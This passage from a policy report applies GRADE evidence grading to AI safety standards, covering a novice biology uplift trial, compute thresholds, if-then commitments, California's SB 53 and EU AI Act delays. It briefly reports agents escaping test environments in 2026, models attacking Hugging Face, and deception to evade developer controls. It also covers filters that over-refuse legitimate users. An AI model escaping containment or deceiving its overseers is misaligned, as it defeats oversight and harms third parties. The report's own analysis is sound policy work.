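- **Indirectness:** the people, the action or the outcome differ from those in the question.
- **Publication bias:** researchers may have left unwelcome results unpublished.

*Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* also gives three reasons to raise a rating: the effect is very large, it grows with the dose, or the known distortions would make it look smaller than it is. The third applies when, for example, the sickest patients received a drug and still did better than the others. The panel normally takes the lowest rating among the critical outcomes as its overall certainty.

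The panel then decides how strong to make the recommendation. WHO lists four main factors: the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, how people value the outcomes, and the resources needed. A strong recommendation implies that nearly all fully informed people would choose the same option. A weak one, also called "conditional", implies that most would but a minority would reasonably choose otherwise.

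Schünemann and colleagues use a type of advanced lung cancer to show how the certainty of evidence differs from the strength of a recommendation. Randomised trials provide high-certainty evidence that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months on average. Some patients would not accept the side effects for so small a gain, so a panel may recommend the combination only weakly.

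According to the handbook's table in *Interpretation of GRADE Recommendations*, officials can turn a strong recommendation into policy in most situations, while a weak one calls for substantial debate. An AI committee that writes "must" when it means "probably should" therefore encourages lawmakers to skip that debate.

### When strong advice on weak evidence is defensible

GRADE guidance discourages strong recommendations when the certainty of the evidence is low or very low, because a panel that is unsure of the benefits and harms can seldom be confident that one outweighs the other. Alexander (2015) sets out the five exceptions GRADE allows in *Clinical Practice and Public Health Guidelines*. The AI examples in the table are invented.

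| Situation | Certainty | Strong recommendation | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening situation | Low for benefit | For an action that may save lives at an acceptable cost | Disconnect an agent that is attacking a hospital's network |
| Uncertain benefit, certain harm | Low for benefit, higher for harm | Against the action | Don't use a filter that blocks many medical questions and may not stop attackers |
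| Benefits may be equal, one option clearly safer or cheaper | Low for benefit, higher for harm | For the safer or cheaper option | Of two filters that seem equally effective, use the one that blocks fewer legitimate users |
| Benefits known to be similar, one option possibly riskier or costlier | Higher for benefit, low for harm | Against the possibly riskier option | Of two equally good training methods, avoid the one that may teach a model to hide its reasoning |
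| Possible catastrophic harm | Low for harm | Against the option that might cause it | Don't publish the weights of a model that might help someone make a pathogen |

MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline-writing software, says a panel can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence when it would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. This test is useful for AI standards too. If a committee recommends a filter and the model turns out to be harmless, the developer can switch the filter off. If it recommends keeping a model's weights private and is wrong, researchers can't use the model for a while, but the developer can still publish the weights later.

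Even within the exceptions, the panel has to use its judgement. *Strong Public Health Recommendations from Weak Evidence?* describes a consortium's guidance on meningococcal disease, an infection that can kill within a day. The consortium made strong recommendations on three of its five research questions, including one where the evidence was very low quality. GRADE guidance at the time gave no objective method for weighing benefits against harms and costs, so the whole consortium had to agree on the balance, with advice from two patients' groups.

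### How often panels go too far

The World Health Organization (WHO) has often gone beyond the five situations. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) covers 456 recommendations that WHO panels graded between 2007 and 2012. Of these, 289 were strong, and 160 of the strong ones, about 55 per cent, were based on evidence of low or very low certainty. Alexander, Brito and colleagues then sorted the 160 in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*.

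| Judgement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted one of the five situations | 25 | 16% |
| The evidence deserved a moderate or high rating | 33 | 21% |
| Statement of good practice | 29 | 18% |
| Should have been conditional | 73 | 46% |

The first row alone makes WHO look worse than it was, because in 62 of the cases the panel had mislabelled good evidence or graded a statement of good practice. The other 98 recommendations did rest on weak evidence, and about three-quarters of them were too strong. Some of the reviewers had helped to develop GRADE, so they were judging other people's use of their own system. They also worked from the written guidelines, so they may have missed any good reasons that a panel didn't write down.

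Alexander interviewed panel members about why they made strong recommendations on weak evidence. Some doubted that conditional recommendations were worth making. Others cited politics, funding and long-standing practice, or were confident of the benefits even though they had rated the evidence low. Methodologists who had worked with the panels also cited financial and other conflicts of interest. The doubts about conditional recommendations have some basis, since *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* notes that WHO's strong recommendations are adopted more often than its weak ones. An AI committee would face the same temptation to sound certain so that its recommendations are adopted.

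Alexander warns that recommending something more strongly than the evidence warrants can entrench practices that later prove harmful and discourage the research that would expose them. For example, a rule requiring a safeguard on every copy of a model, with no exemption for research, would stop anyone from measuring what the model does without the safeguard.

Other panels have done better. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* reports that 64 per cent of the strong recommendations in eight national guidelines had weak evidence behind them. Most of those fit one of the five situations, but none of the guidelines explained this to readers. An AI committee could add one sentence naming the situation it is relying on.

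A committee should apply these limits to expert consensus too. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* examines American heart and cancer guidelines and argues that panels seem to treat the label "consensus" as permission to be less disciplined. This matters for AI because most AI standards are expert consensus of some kind.

### A worked example: the biological safeguards of 2025

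When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it took the precaution of adding stronger safeguards to keep the model from helping people make biological and similar weapons. OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Both companies were especially concerned about novices, people with basic technical training who might do with AI what they couldn't do alone.

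*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that concern directly, but too late to inform either decision. The trial began on 26 June 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. It randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges.

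The participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in four-hour sessions. Their five tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence but used harmless materials. To succeed on the main measure, participants had to complete three of the tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

In the AI group, four of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The risk ratio was 0.79, which suggests that AI reduced success by 21 per cent. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 and AI would have appeared to increase success by 18 per cent.

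The researchers had expected 40.4 per cent of the AI group and 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish, or about 31 people and 14. They calculate that, with far fewer successes than planned, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew the cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

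After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval) and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all.

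A GRADE panel might summarise the evidence as follows.

| Outcome | Ratio, AI to internet | 95% interval | Suggested certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Low |
| Success at a typical task, pooled afterwards | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | Low |
| Making a real biological weapon | No data | No data | Very low |

The evidence starts with a rating of high because the trial was randomised. The participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their samples did not, and an independent statistician randomly assigned the participants. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, but had no authority over the design. A panel could reasonably decide that none of this lowers the rating.

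Imprecision lowers the certainty rating by two levels, to low. Out of 1,000 novices with only the internet, about 66 would complete the core tasks. With AI, the best estimate is 52, but the interval runs from 16 to 172. The pooled estimate is more precise, but its interval still includes no effect, and the researchers devised the analysis after learning that completion rates were low. A panel might lower the pooled estimate's rating by one level for each of these two problems.

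For a real weapon, the rating drops further, to very low, because the evidence is indirect. The trial's participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and they were not determined attackers.

A panel should not summarize this as "AI doesn't help novices", because the trial's interval includes both of the effects predicted beforehand. The researchers had expected AI to make success 2.1 times as likely, and a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 2.25 times. Both groups were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed at all. The trial is better evidence against very large effects, since the pooled interval for a typical task excludes anything above about 2.6 times.

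### What the trial implies for the precaution

The trial addresses only part of the case for the safeguards. It compares using models without safeguards to using no models, which helps to show how much assistance there was to block, but not whether the safeguards would have blocked it. It is also more relevant to Anthropic's decision than to OpenAI's, because the researchers' list of models doesn't include ChatGPT agent.

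Releasing Claude Opus 4 without the extra safeguards might have helped someone cause a catastrophe, though the evidence for this has very low certainty. GRADE would therefore allow a strong recommendation against such a release, under the last of the five situations. But if the safeguards had blocked a large share of ordinary biology work, a critic could have cited the situation of "uncertain benefit, certain harm" and strongly recommended against the safeguards. The same weak evidence would then support opposite recommendations. To choose between them, a panel would need figures on how many legitimate users the safeguards refused and how much harm those refusals did.

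If those costs were small, the 2025 precautions were reasonable when the companies took them, and the trial doesn't show that they were a mistake. It does weaken the case for more expensive measures aimed at novices who use models of that generation.

The trial doesn't show how much later models help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. They note that biology-specific tools released since then make fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the weaknesses that held their participants back. Users are also likely to become more skilled at getting help from AI. A developer in December 2026 therefore couldn't cite the trial as a reason to remove safeguards from a current model. If a committee recommends such safeguards as a precaution, it should state in advance what evidence would lead it to reconsider.

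### No trials of catastrophes

This example suits GRADE fairly well because someone was able to run a randomised trial. Nobody can run one on AI catastrophes, so almost every estimate of catastrophic risk would get the lowest rating, and the ratings would not separate well-supported concerns from speculation.

A committee could partly solve this by rating the evidence for each link in the chain separately. For a biological attack, it might ask whether the model gives accurate instructions, whether a novice can follow them, whether the novice can get the materials, and whether a safeguard would interrupt the process. The evidence for some links could reach moderate or high certainty. The committee could not be more certain about the whole chain than about its least certain link, but it would know which link most needed research.

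Climate science offers another approach, which Bommasani (2025) describes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. When Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) authors can't agree on a question, they use standard terms tied to stated ranges of probability, such as "likely" for at least 66 per cent, and may describe competing interpretations. This works for claims that no trial could test, but it requires experts whose probability estimates can be trusted, and forecasters did badly on the Hong trial. Bommasani found no established process for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy, while public health already had GRADE for scoring evidence.

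Committees could also overuse the exception for catastrophic harm, since WHO's panels exceeded the limits even with medicines, whose effects are measurable. A committee that uses the exception should explain how the harm could happen and the downsides of the precaution.

### Evidence that expires

Health reviewers occasionally treat old trials as indirect evidence. *Comparative effectiveness of interventions to facilitate deprescription of benzodiazepines*, a review of ways to help people stop taking sedatives, does this for non-drug methods that researchers mostly tested before 2000. For example, leaflets sent by post may work less well now that people get so much information online.

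In AI, the same problem can arise within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the eight weeks of the Hong trial, and the AI group got access to both. The treatment therefore changed while the researchers were measuring its effect, and the trial was published six months after it ended.

Some findings go out of date faster than others. If an older model could help with a dangerous task, a more capable successor probably can too, unless its developer has done something to prevent it. But a finding that a model could not help may stop being true with the next release, so a committee should lower its certainty in reassuring results sooner than in worrying ones. Evidence that a safeguard works also goes out of date quickly, because attackers improve and the safeguard may behave differently on a new model.

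### Results that depend on how hard testers try

The result of an AI test depends partly on how skilfully the tester uses the model, whereas a drug trial gives patients a fixed dose. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it will solve it at least once in ten attempts 65 per cent of the time. Both figures are correct, but a committee that sees only one could badly misjudge the model. The same problem arose with the participants in the Hong trial, who received four hours of training in using AI. In the AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

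The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of AI institutes, addressed this problem in July 2026. Its *Best Practice* (2026) guides outside evaluators on automated tests, in which software scores the answers. The network's members recommend that evaluators first state why they are running a test and define exactly what it should measure. The evaluators then experiment with prompts and settings to bring out the model's abilities, a process called "capability elicitation".

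The network's main warning is to keep the questions used for this tuning separate from those used for the final score. It suggests using two to five questions for early exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 per cent of the rest for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. Suppose evaluators try 20 equally good prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50 per cent. If the scores vary independently, the best prompt will score about 63 per cent by luck alone, and testing it on new questions removes that error.

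Splitting a test into separate sets makes the final score less precise. If a test has 200 questions and evaluators keep 50 for the final score, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 7 if they use all 200. The network wants evaluators to report this uncertainty, which would let a committee judge imprecision as GRADE requires. It also wants them to record the number of attempts, the reasoning effort, whether safeguards were on, and which settings they tried and rejected. It notes that worst-case results may be more suitable than averages for risk assessments.

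NAAIMES also advises evaluators to report any sign that a model has recognised a test, but a model that gives no sign may still have recognised it. In GRADE's terms, this possibility is a reason to suspect both bias and indirectness, and nobody yet knows how to measure how large the problem is.

The guidance would make individual tests easier to grade, but it excludes several topics a standards committee needs covered: uplift trials, attacks on safeguards, most of the special problems of testing agents, and the interpretation of results. The network plans to address agents next, according to the AI Security Institute. France's institute, INESIA, has advised evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. A committee could do this before commissioning a test by writing down what score would move its recommendation from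 conditional to strong.

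## Choosing what form the requirement takes

A committee that has decided how firmly to recommend something still has to put it in a form that developers can follow. Suppose it fears that new models will help people break into computer systems. It could impose duties on the developers of all models above a certain size, require a particular safeguard, have developers promise to add safeguards if a test reveals a dangerous ability, or make them publish their test results. These forms differ in how much the committee has to know beforehand and in how they can fail.

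| Form | What the committee must know in advance | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | A quantity that people can measure and that rises with the danger | The quantity stops tracking the danger, or companies stay just below the line |
| Prescribed practice | That the practice works, and will still work once everyone has to follow it | Organisations go on following it after it has stopped helping |
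| If-then commitment | Which ability is dangerous, how to detect it and which safeguard would be enough | People can't agree that the "if" has happened, or find out too late |
| Duty to disclose or report | Which information would change a decision, and who will read it | Companies file reports that nobody can check or use |

A disclosure duty requires the least knowledge of the risk, so it can be worth imposing while a committee is still unsure whether the risk is real. Most standards combine several forms. California's SB 53, for example, uses numerical thresholds to decide which companies must publish their if-then commitments.

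### Compute thresholds in the EU and California

Some industries have a numerical limit on the risk itself. American nuclear operators must show that the chance of reactor core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, according to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. A hundred reactors at that limit would have about one such accident a century. Engineers can estimate these odds because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI models, so lawmakers chose to use the computing power used in training, which they could measure.

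Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (DATUREX, *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). The developer then has extra duties, including risk assessment, adversarial testing and incident reporting. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that these thresholds aim to cover the largest developers and spare smaller companies.

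Both numbers appear to be current. The EU's dates from 2023. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and governments wanted an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. No amendment has come to light since. California's took effect with the rest of SB 53 on 1 January 2026.

A developer can estimate its position with a simple formula:

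training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust it. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the calculation includes only that fraction.

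| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above the EU line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Same model, more data | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

The figure for Llama matches an estimate by Austria's regulator, quoted in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The invented model crosses the EU line at about 16.7 trillion tokens, only 11 per cent more than it started with. That much extra text is unlikely to make a harmless model dangerous, but it abruptly changes the developer's legal duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stop just short of California's line for this reason. The temptation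 is probably greatest for companies a little behind the leaders, since the leaders compete on capability and can afford the paperwork.

Lawmakers had good reasons to choose compute. A developer has to budget for chips before training starts, so it knows early whether a rule will apply. Outsiders can roughly estimate compute from a model's size and data. For years, the models trained with the most compute were also generally the most capable. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and advises against using it to decide which safeguards a model needs.

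Compute has become a weaker guide because developers keep learning to do more with less of it. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for three years after the EU settled on its threshold, a developer at the end of 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 4.4 × 10²³, 23 times fewer. But the 95 per cent interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, so the reduction could be anything from 6-fold to almost 150-fold.

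DeepSeek-V3, for example, beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or let a model work for longer on each answer. The extra work uses compute after training has finished, so the threshold doesn't count it.

The EU threshold therefore errs in both directions. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and many of them may be unremarkable by current standards. Raising the threshold would exempt those models, but it would also exempt more of the efficient models that may be dangerous. The AI Act partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model shouldn't be covered. The threshold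 then mainly determines whether the Commission or the developer has to make the argument. SB 53's definition of a frontier model has no such exceptions, although the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day require further legislation.

Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* lists the other measures they would consider, such as benchmark scores and the number of commercial users. Both are closer to what a regulator cares about, but a developer learns its benchmark scores during or after training and its user numbers only after release, when a rule about how to train the model safely is no longer much use.

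### NIST's password rules

A committee can avoid setting thresholds by requiring everyone to follow the same practice. Auditors like this because it is easy to check, but the practice has to work. The password rules that most office workers have had to follow, for example, didn't work very well.

In 2004, NIST published guidance for US federal agencies on proving identity online. Bill Burr, who wrote the appendix on passwords, had little data on how people choose them. He told the Wall Street Journal in 2017 that he had asked to study real passwords on NIST's network and the administrators had refused. He relied heavily on a paper from the mid-1980s instead.

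The appendix measured a password's strength in bits, each of which doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. It gave an ordinary eight-character password 18 bits. A rule requiring capitals and non-letter characters added 6 more, as though it made the password 64 times harder to guess. But people capitalised the first letter and put a digit or an exclamation mark at the end, and attackers soon programmed their software to try these patterns early. Burr's advice also encouraged regular password changes, and many organisations settled on every 90 days. Universities, banks and employers around the world adopted similar rules.

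Better data became available in 2009, when a hacker stole 32 million passwords from the company RockYou and the list ended up online. In 2010, Matt Weir and colleagues used the list to show that NIST's way of scoring passwords poorly predicted how well they resisted attack. The same year, Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter published a study of more than 7,700 old university accounts whose owners had to change their passwords regularly. People made small, predictable changes, so for 41 per cent of the passwords the researchers attacked, someone who knew an earlier one could find the next within about three seconds.

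NIST reversed its advice in 2017, telling organisations that they should not require passwords to mix character types or be changed regularly, and should instead reject passwords that appear on lists of common or stolen ones. Burr told the newspaper, "Much of what I did I now regret." In 2025, 21 years after the original advice, NIST changed "should not" to "shall not" and set a minimum length of 15 characters where a password is the only protection.

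The payment card industry's 2022 security standard still required password changes every 90 days where a password was the only protection, unless the company continuously checked the security of its accounts. A company could meet this requirement by showing an auditor that every employee had changed their password on time, even if the new passwords were easy to guess.

Burr's rules were a reasonable guess in 2004, but they depended on how people would react, which he had no way to study and NIST had no routine way to check afterwards. An AI committee would run the same risk if it required every model to refuse a fixed list of dangerous topics. An auditor could test the refusals in an afternoon, but users could learn to rephrase their questions. Prescribing a practice is safer when its purpose is simple and few people gain by working around it, as with keeping secure logs of what an AI agent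 does. The practices for AI agent incidents that three US agencies published in October 2026 are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

### If-then commitments

Under an if-then commitment, a developer names a dangerous ability in advance and promises a safeguard if a model turns out to have it. Holden Karnofsky set out the reasoning in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, if a model could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure users couldn't easily get that help. People can agree to this whether they expect such a model next year or in 2050, and developers don't have to put the strongest safeguards in place until they need them.

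Companies usually arrange these commitments by rising levels of capability. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar level for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons.

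Defining the "if" is the hard part. A committee might replace "meaningful" with a number and say that safeguards begin when AI doubles a novice's chance of success. It might still not know whether safeguards are required, because the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were compatible both with no help at all and with more than a doubling. Given those results, a commitment that applies unless someone has *ruled out* a doubling would have taken effect, but one that applies only once someone has *shown* a doubling would not. This choice about the burden of proof matters more than the exact number, and Anthropic chose the cautious option when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

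Automated tests are cheaper to repeat than laboratory trials, but they misclassify some models near the threshold. Suppose a commitment takes effect when a model solves at least 50 of 100 independent hacking tasks. A model with a true success rate of 55 per cent will score below 50 about 13 per cent of the time and avoid the commitment, while one with a true rate of 45 per cent will trigger it about 18 per cent of the time. Lowering the threshold to 40 tasks applies the commitment to the more capable model 99.9 per cent of the time, but also to the less capable one 87 per cent of the time. A committee that considers a missed danger much worse than an unnecessary safeguard should accept those false alarms.

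Many tests take place shortly before release, which may also be too late, because the agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 did so while their developers were still testing them. Anthropic's original 2023 policy partly addressed this by calling for tests during training after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A developer also needs time to build the safeguard. If it has promised to hold a model back until the safeguard is ready, a positive test can cost it months of sales, yet it usually designs the test and interprets the score itself.

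Behrens and Özcan find that AI risk management relies on a "loosely defined" condition, possibly followed by an equally loose response. In the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, by contrast, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, companies have to show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors return to check. AI developers could move in that direction without a scientific breakthrough by publishing the exact test and the threshold score, and having someone else run the test.

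### What SB 53 makes companies disclose

California's SB 53 leaves the content of safety rules to the companies and makes them public. Large frontier developers must:

- publish a framework that covers ten topics, including their capability thresholds, their safeguards and their use of outside assessors, and then follow it
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved
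- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury

Frontier developers with less revenue must also report incidents, but their model reports need only cover basics such as intended uses. A company may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why, but it must keep the full text for five years. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Each penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, so the publicity may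 hurt more than the fine.

Making companies obey their own frameworks turns voluntary if-then commitments into legal ones. It also gives their lawyers a reason to make the next framework vaguer, so that the company has fewer specific commitments to break. And because each developer chooses its own thresholds, the frameworks may be hard to compare. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

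The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or injury
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

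In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the attack probably falls outside the first three categories. Whether it fits the last depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI and how much catastrophic risk their behaviour revealed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates want a lower reporting threshold so that companies have to disclose events like this one. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in November, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that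 every major lab has identified.

A vague word could delay reports even when an incident clearly qualifies. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the law doesn't define "discover". If an agent misbehaves in January, an engineer notices odd logs in February and a manager confirms the cause in March, the company could argue that its 15 days to report started in either February or March.

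### Has disclosure produced useful evidence?

Outsiders can't yet tell how much the state has learned from the incident reports. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. The frameworks and model reports are public, but companies write them about themselves.

The fullest study so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published in November, which Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Its summary describes SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because the law generates information that later policies can use, though it does not claim that this has already happened. It calls the law a "critical first step" and says that California still has to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government learns enough about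 serious incidents. It also says that early choices, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape how the state manages risks for years.

That is a sensible assessment, though it comes from people close to the law. Singer was a lead writer of the California report that first proposed the "trust but verify" approach, and his co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, co-led the report. The study discloses these connections. They gave both men good reason to present the law as a success, so their call for fuller reporting deserves some weight.

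More reports would help only if officials could interpret them. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, but that count means little without the total number of agent runs. Eighty incidents in 10,000 runs would be a rate of 0.8 per cent, while 80 in 10 million would be a thousandth of that. SB 53's incident form covers the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A committee that wanted to learn how often safeguards fail would also ask how many runs took place, which safeguards were on and who noticed the problem.

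In November 2026, a panel convened by Governor Newsom recommended widening incident reporting, cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and licensing independent auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, because an auditor who depends on a company's goodwill may go easy on it. If adopted, these recommendations would address the main weakness of SB 53 as a source of evidence, which is that nobody routinely checks what the companies write.

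### The EU's goals and the standards that came late

The EU's AI Act also leaves much of the detail to others, but it specifies results. It requires a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A law like this doesn't become outdated as quickly as a list of practices, because developers can change their methods while the goal stays the same. Behrens and Özcan describe how Britain regulates nuclear plants in a similar way. Operators must cut risks as far as they reasonably can and show that the cost of going further would be disproportionate to the benefit. The regulator judges each plant separately, which takes experienced inspectors. Few authorities have such inspectors for AI, so companies need someone to define "appropriate" for them.

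The EU's code of practice combines several forms of requirement for the most capable general-purpose models, in the ten commitments of its safety and security chapter. Developers write a safety framework, then identify and analyse four kinds of risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set measurable risk tiers, with a margin for error, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, which is an if-then commitment. They also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, and is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore fit the code's categories more easily than California's.

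Even the code needs interpreting. Commitment 8 requires developers to assign four roles for managing systemic risk within the company (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), to give the people in them enough money, information and computing power, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". In October 2026, fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* offered a legal analysis of this commitment, with a checklist for assigning the roles. A company can easily satisfy a goal like "healthy risk culture" on paper, so such guidance is useful, but each addition brings back some of the prescription that a goal-based law is meant to avoid.

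For high-risk systems, the EU relied on harmonised standards instead. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, more than a year before the duties were due to begin. The standards bodies missed that deadline. They had to reach consensus among many national delegations on a subject with little settled practice, and they could not simply adopt existing international standards. The EU's Joint Research Centre pointed out in 2024 that those standards mostly deal with risks to an organisation's own aims, while the AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed delayed drafts to skip a final vote.

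That was too late for the original timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin only after it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* explains. The European Parliament agreed to a delay but didn't want the start to depend on a Commission decision. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set fixed dates instead.

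| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as recruitment, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier of the original dates, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. It did not defer the duties on general-purpose models. Independent experts had drafted the code of practice for those models in less than a year, while the standards bodies were still working on harmonised standards after three. The comparison is a little unfair, because a harmonised standard has to be precise enough for a company to rely on in court. It still suggests that a legislature in a hurry should ask for a short code first and a full standard later.

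The delay spares companies from having to guess what "appropriate" means, but people whom a faulty recruitment system rejects in 2027 will have less protection than the original law would have given them. With fixed dates, everyone at least knows when that protection should begin. If the standards are late again, companies could still be guessing when the rules take effect, but the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies fail to deliver. The Commission would need to start well before December 2027 to give companies time to comply.

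## How lobbying changes a standard

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, published an open letter calling for a two-year pause to the AI Act. Four months later the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. But the harmonised standards were also late, so, as in most cases of suspected lobbying, the timing doesn't show whether the Commission was giving in to the companies or dealing with the missing standards.

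Lobbying means trying to influence the people who decide on a rule. Companies, charities, trade unions and foreign governments do it.

| Route | How it works | What an outsider can check |
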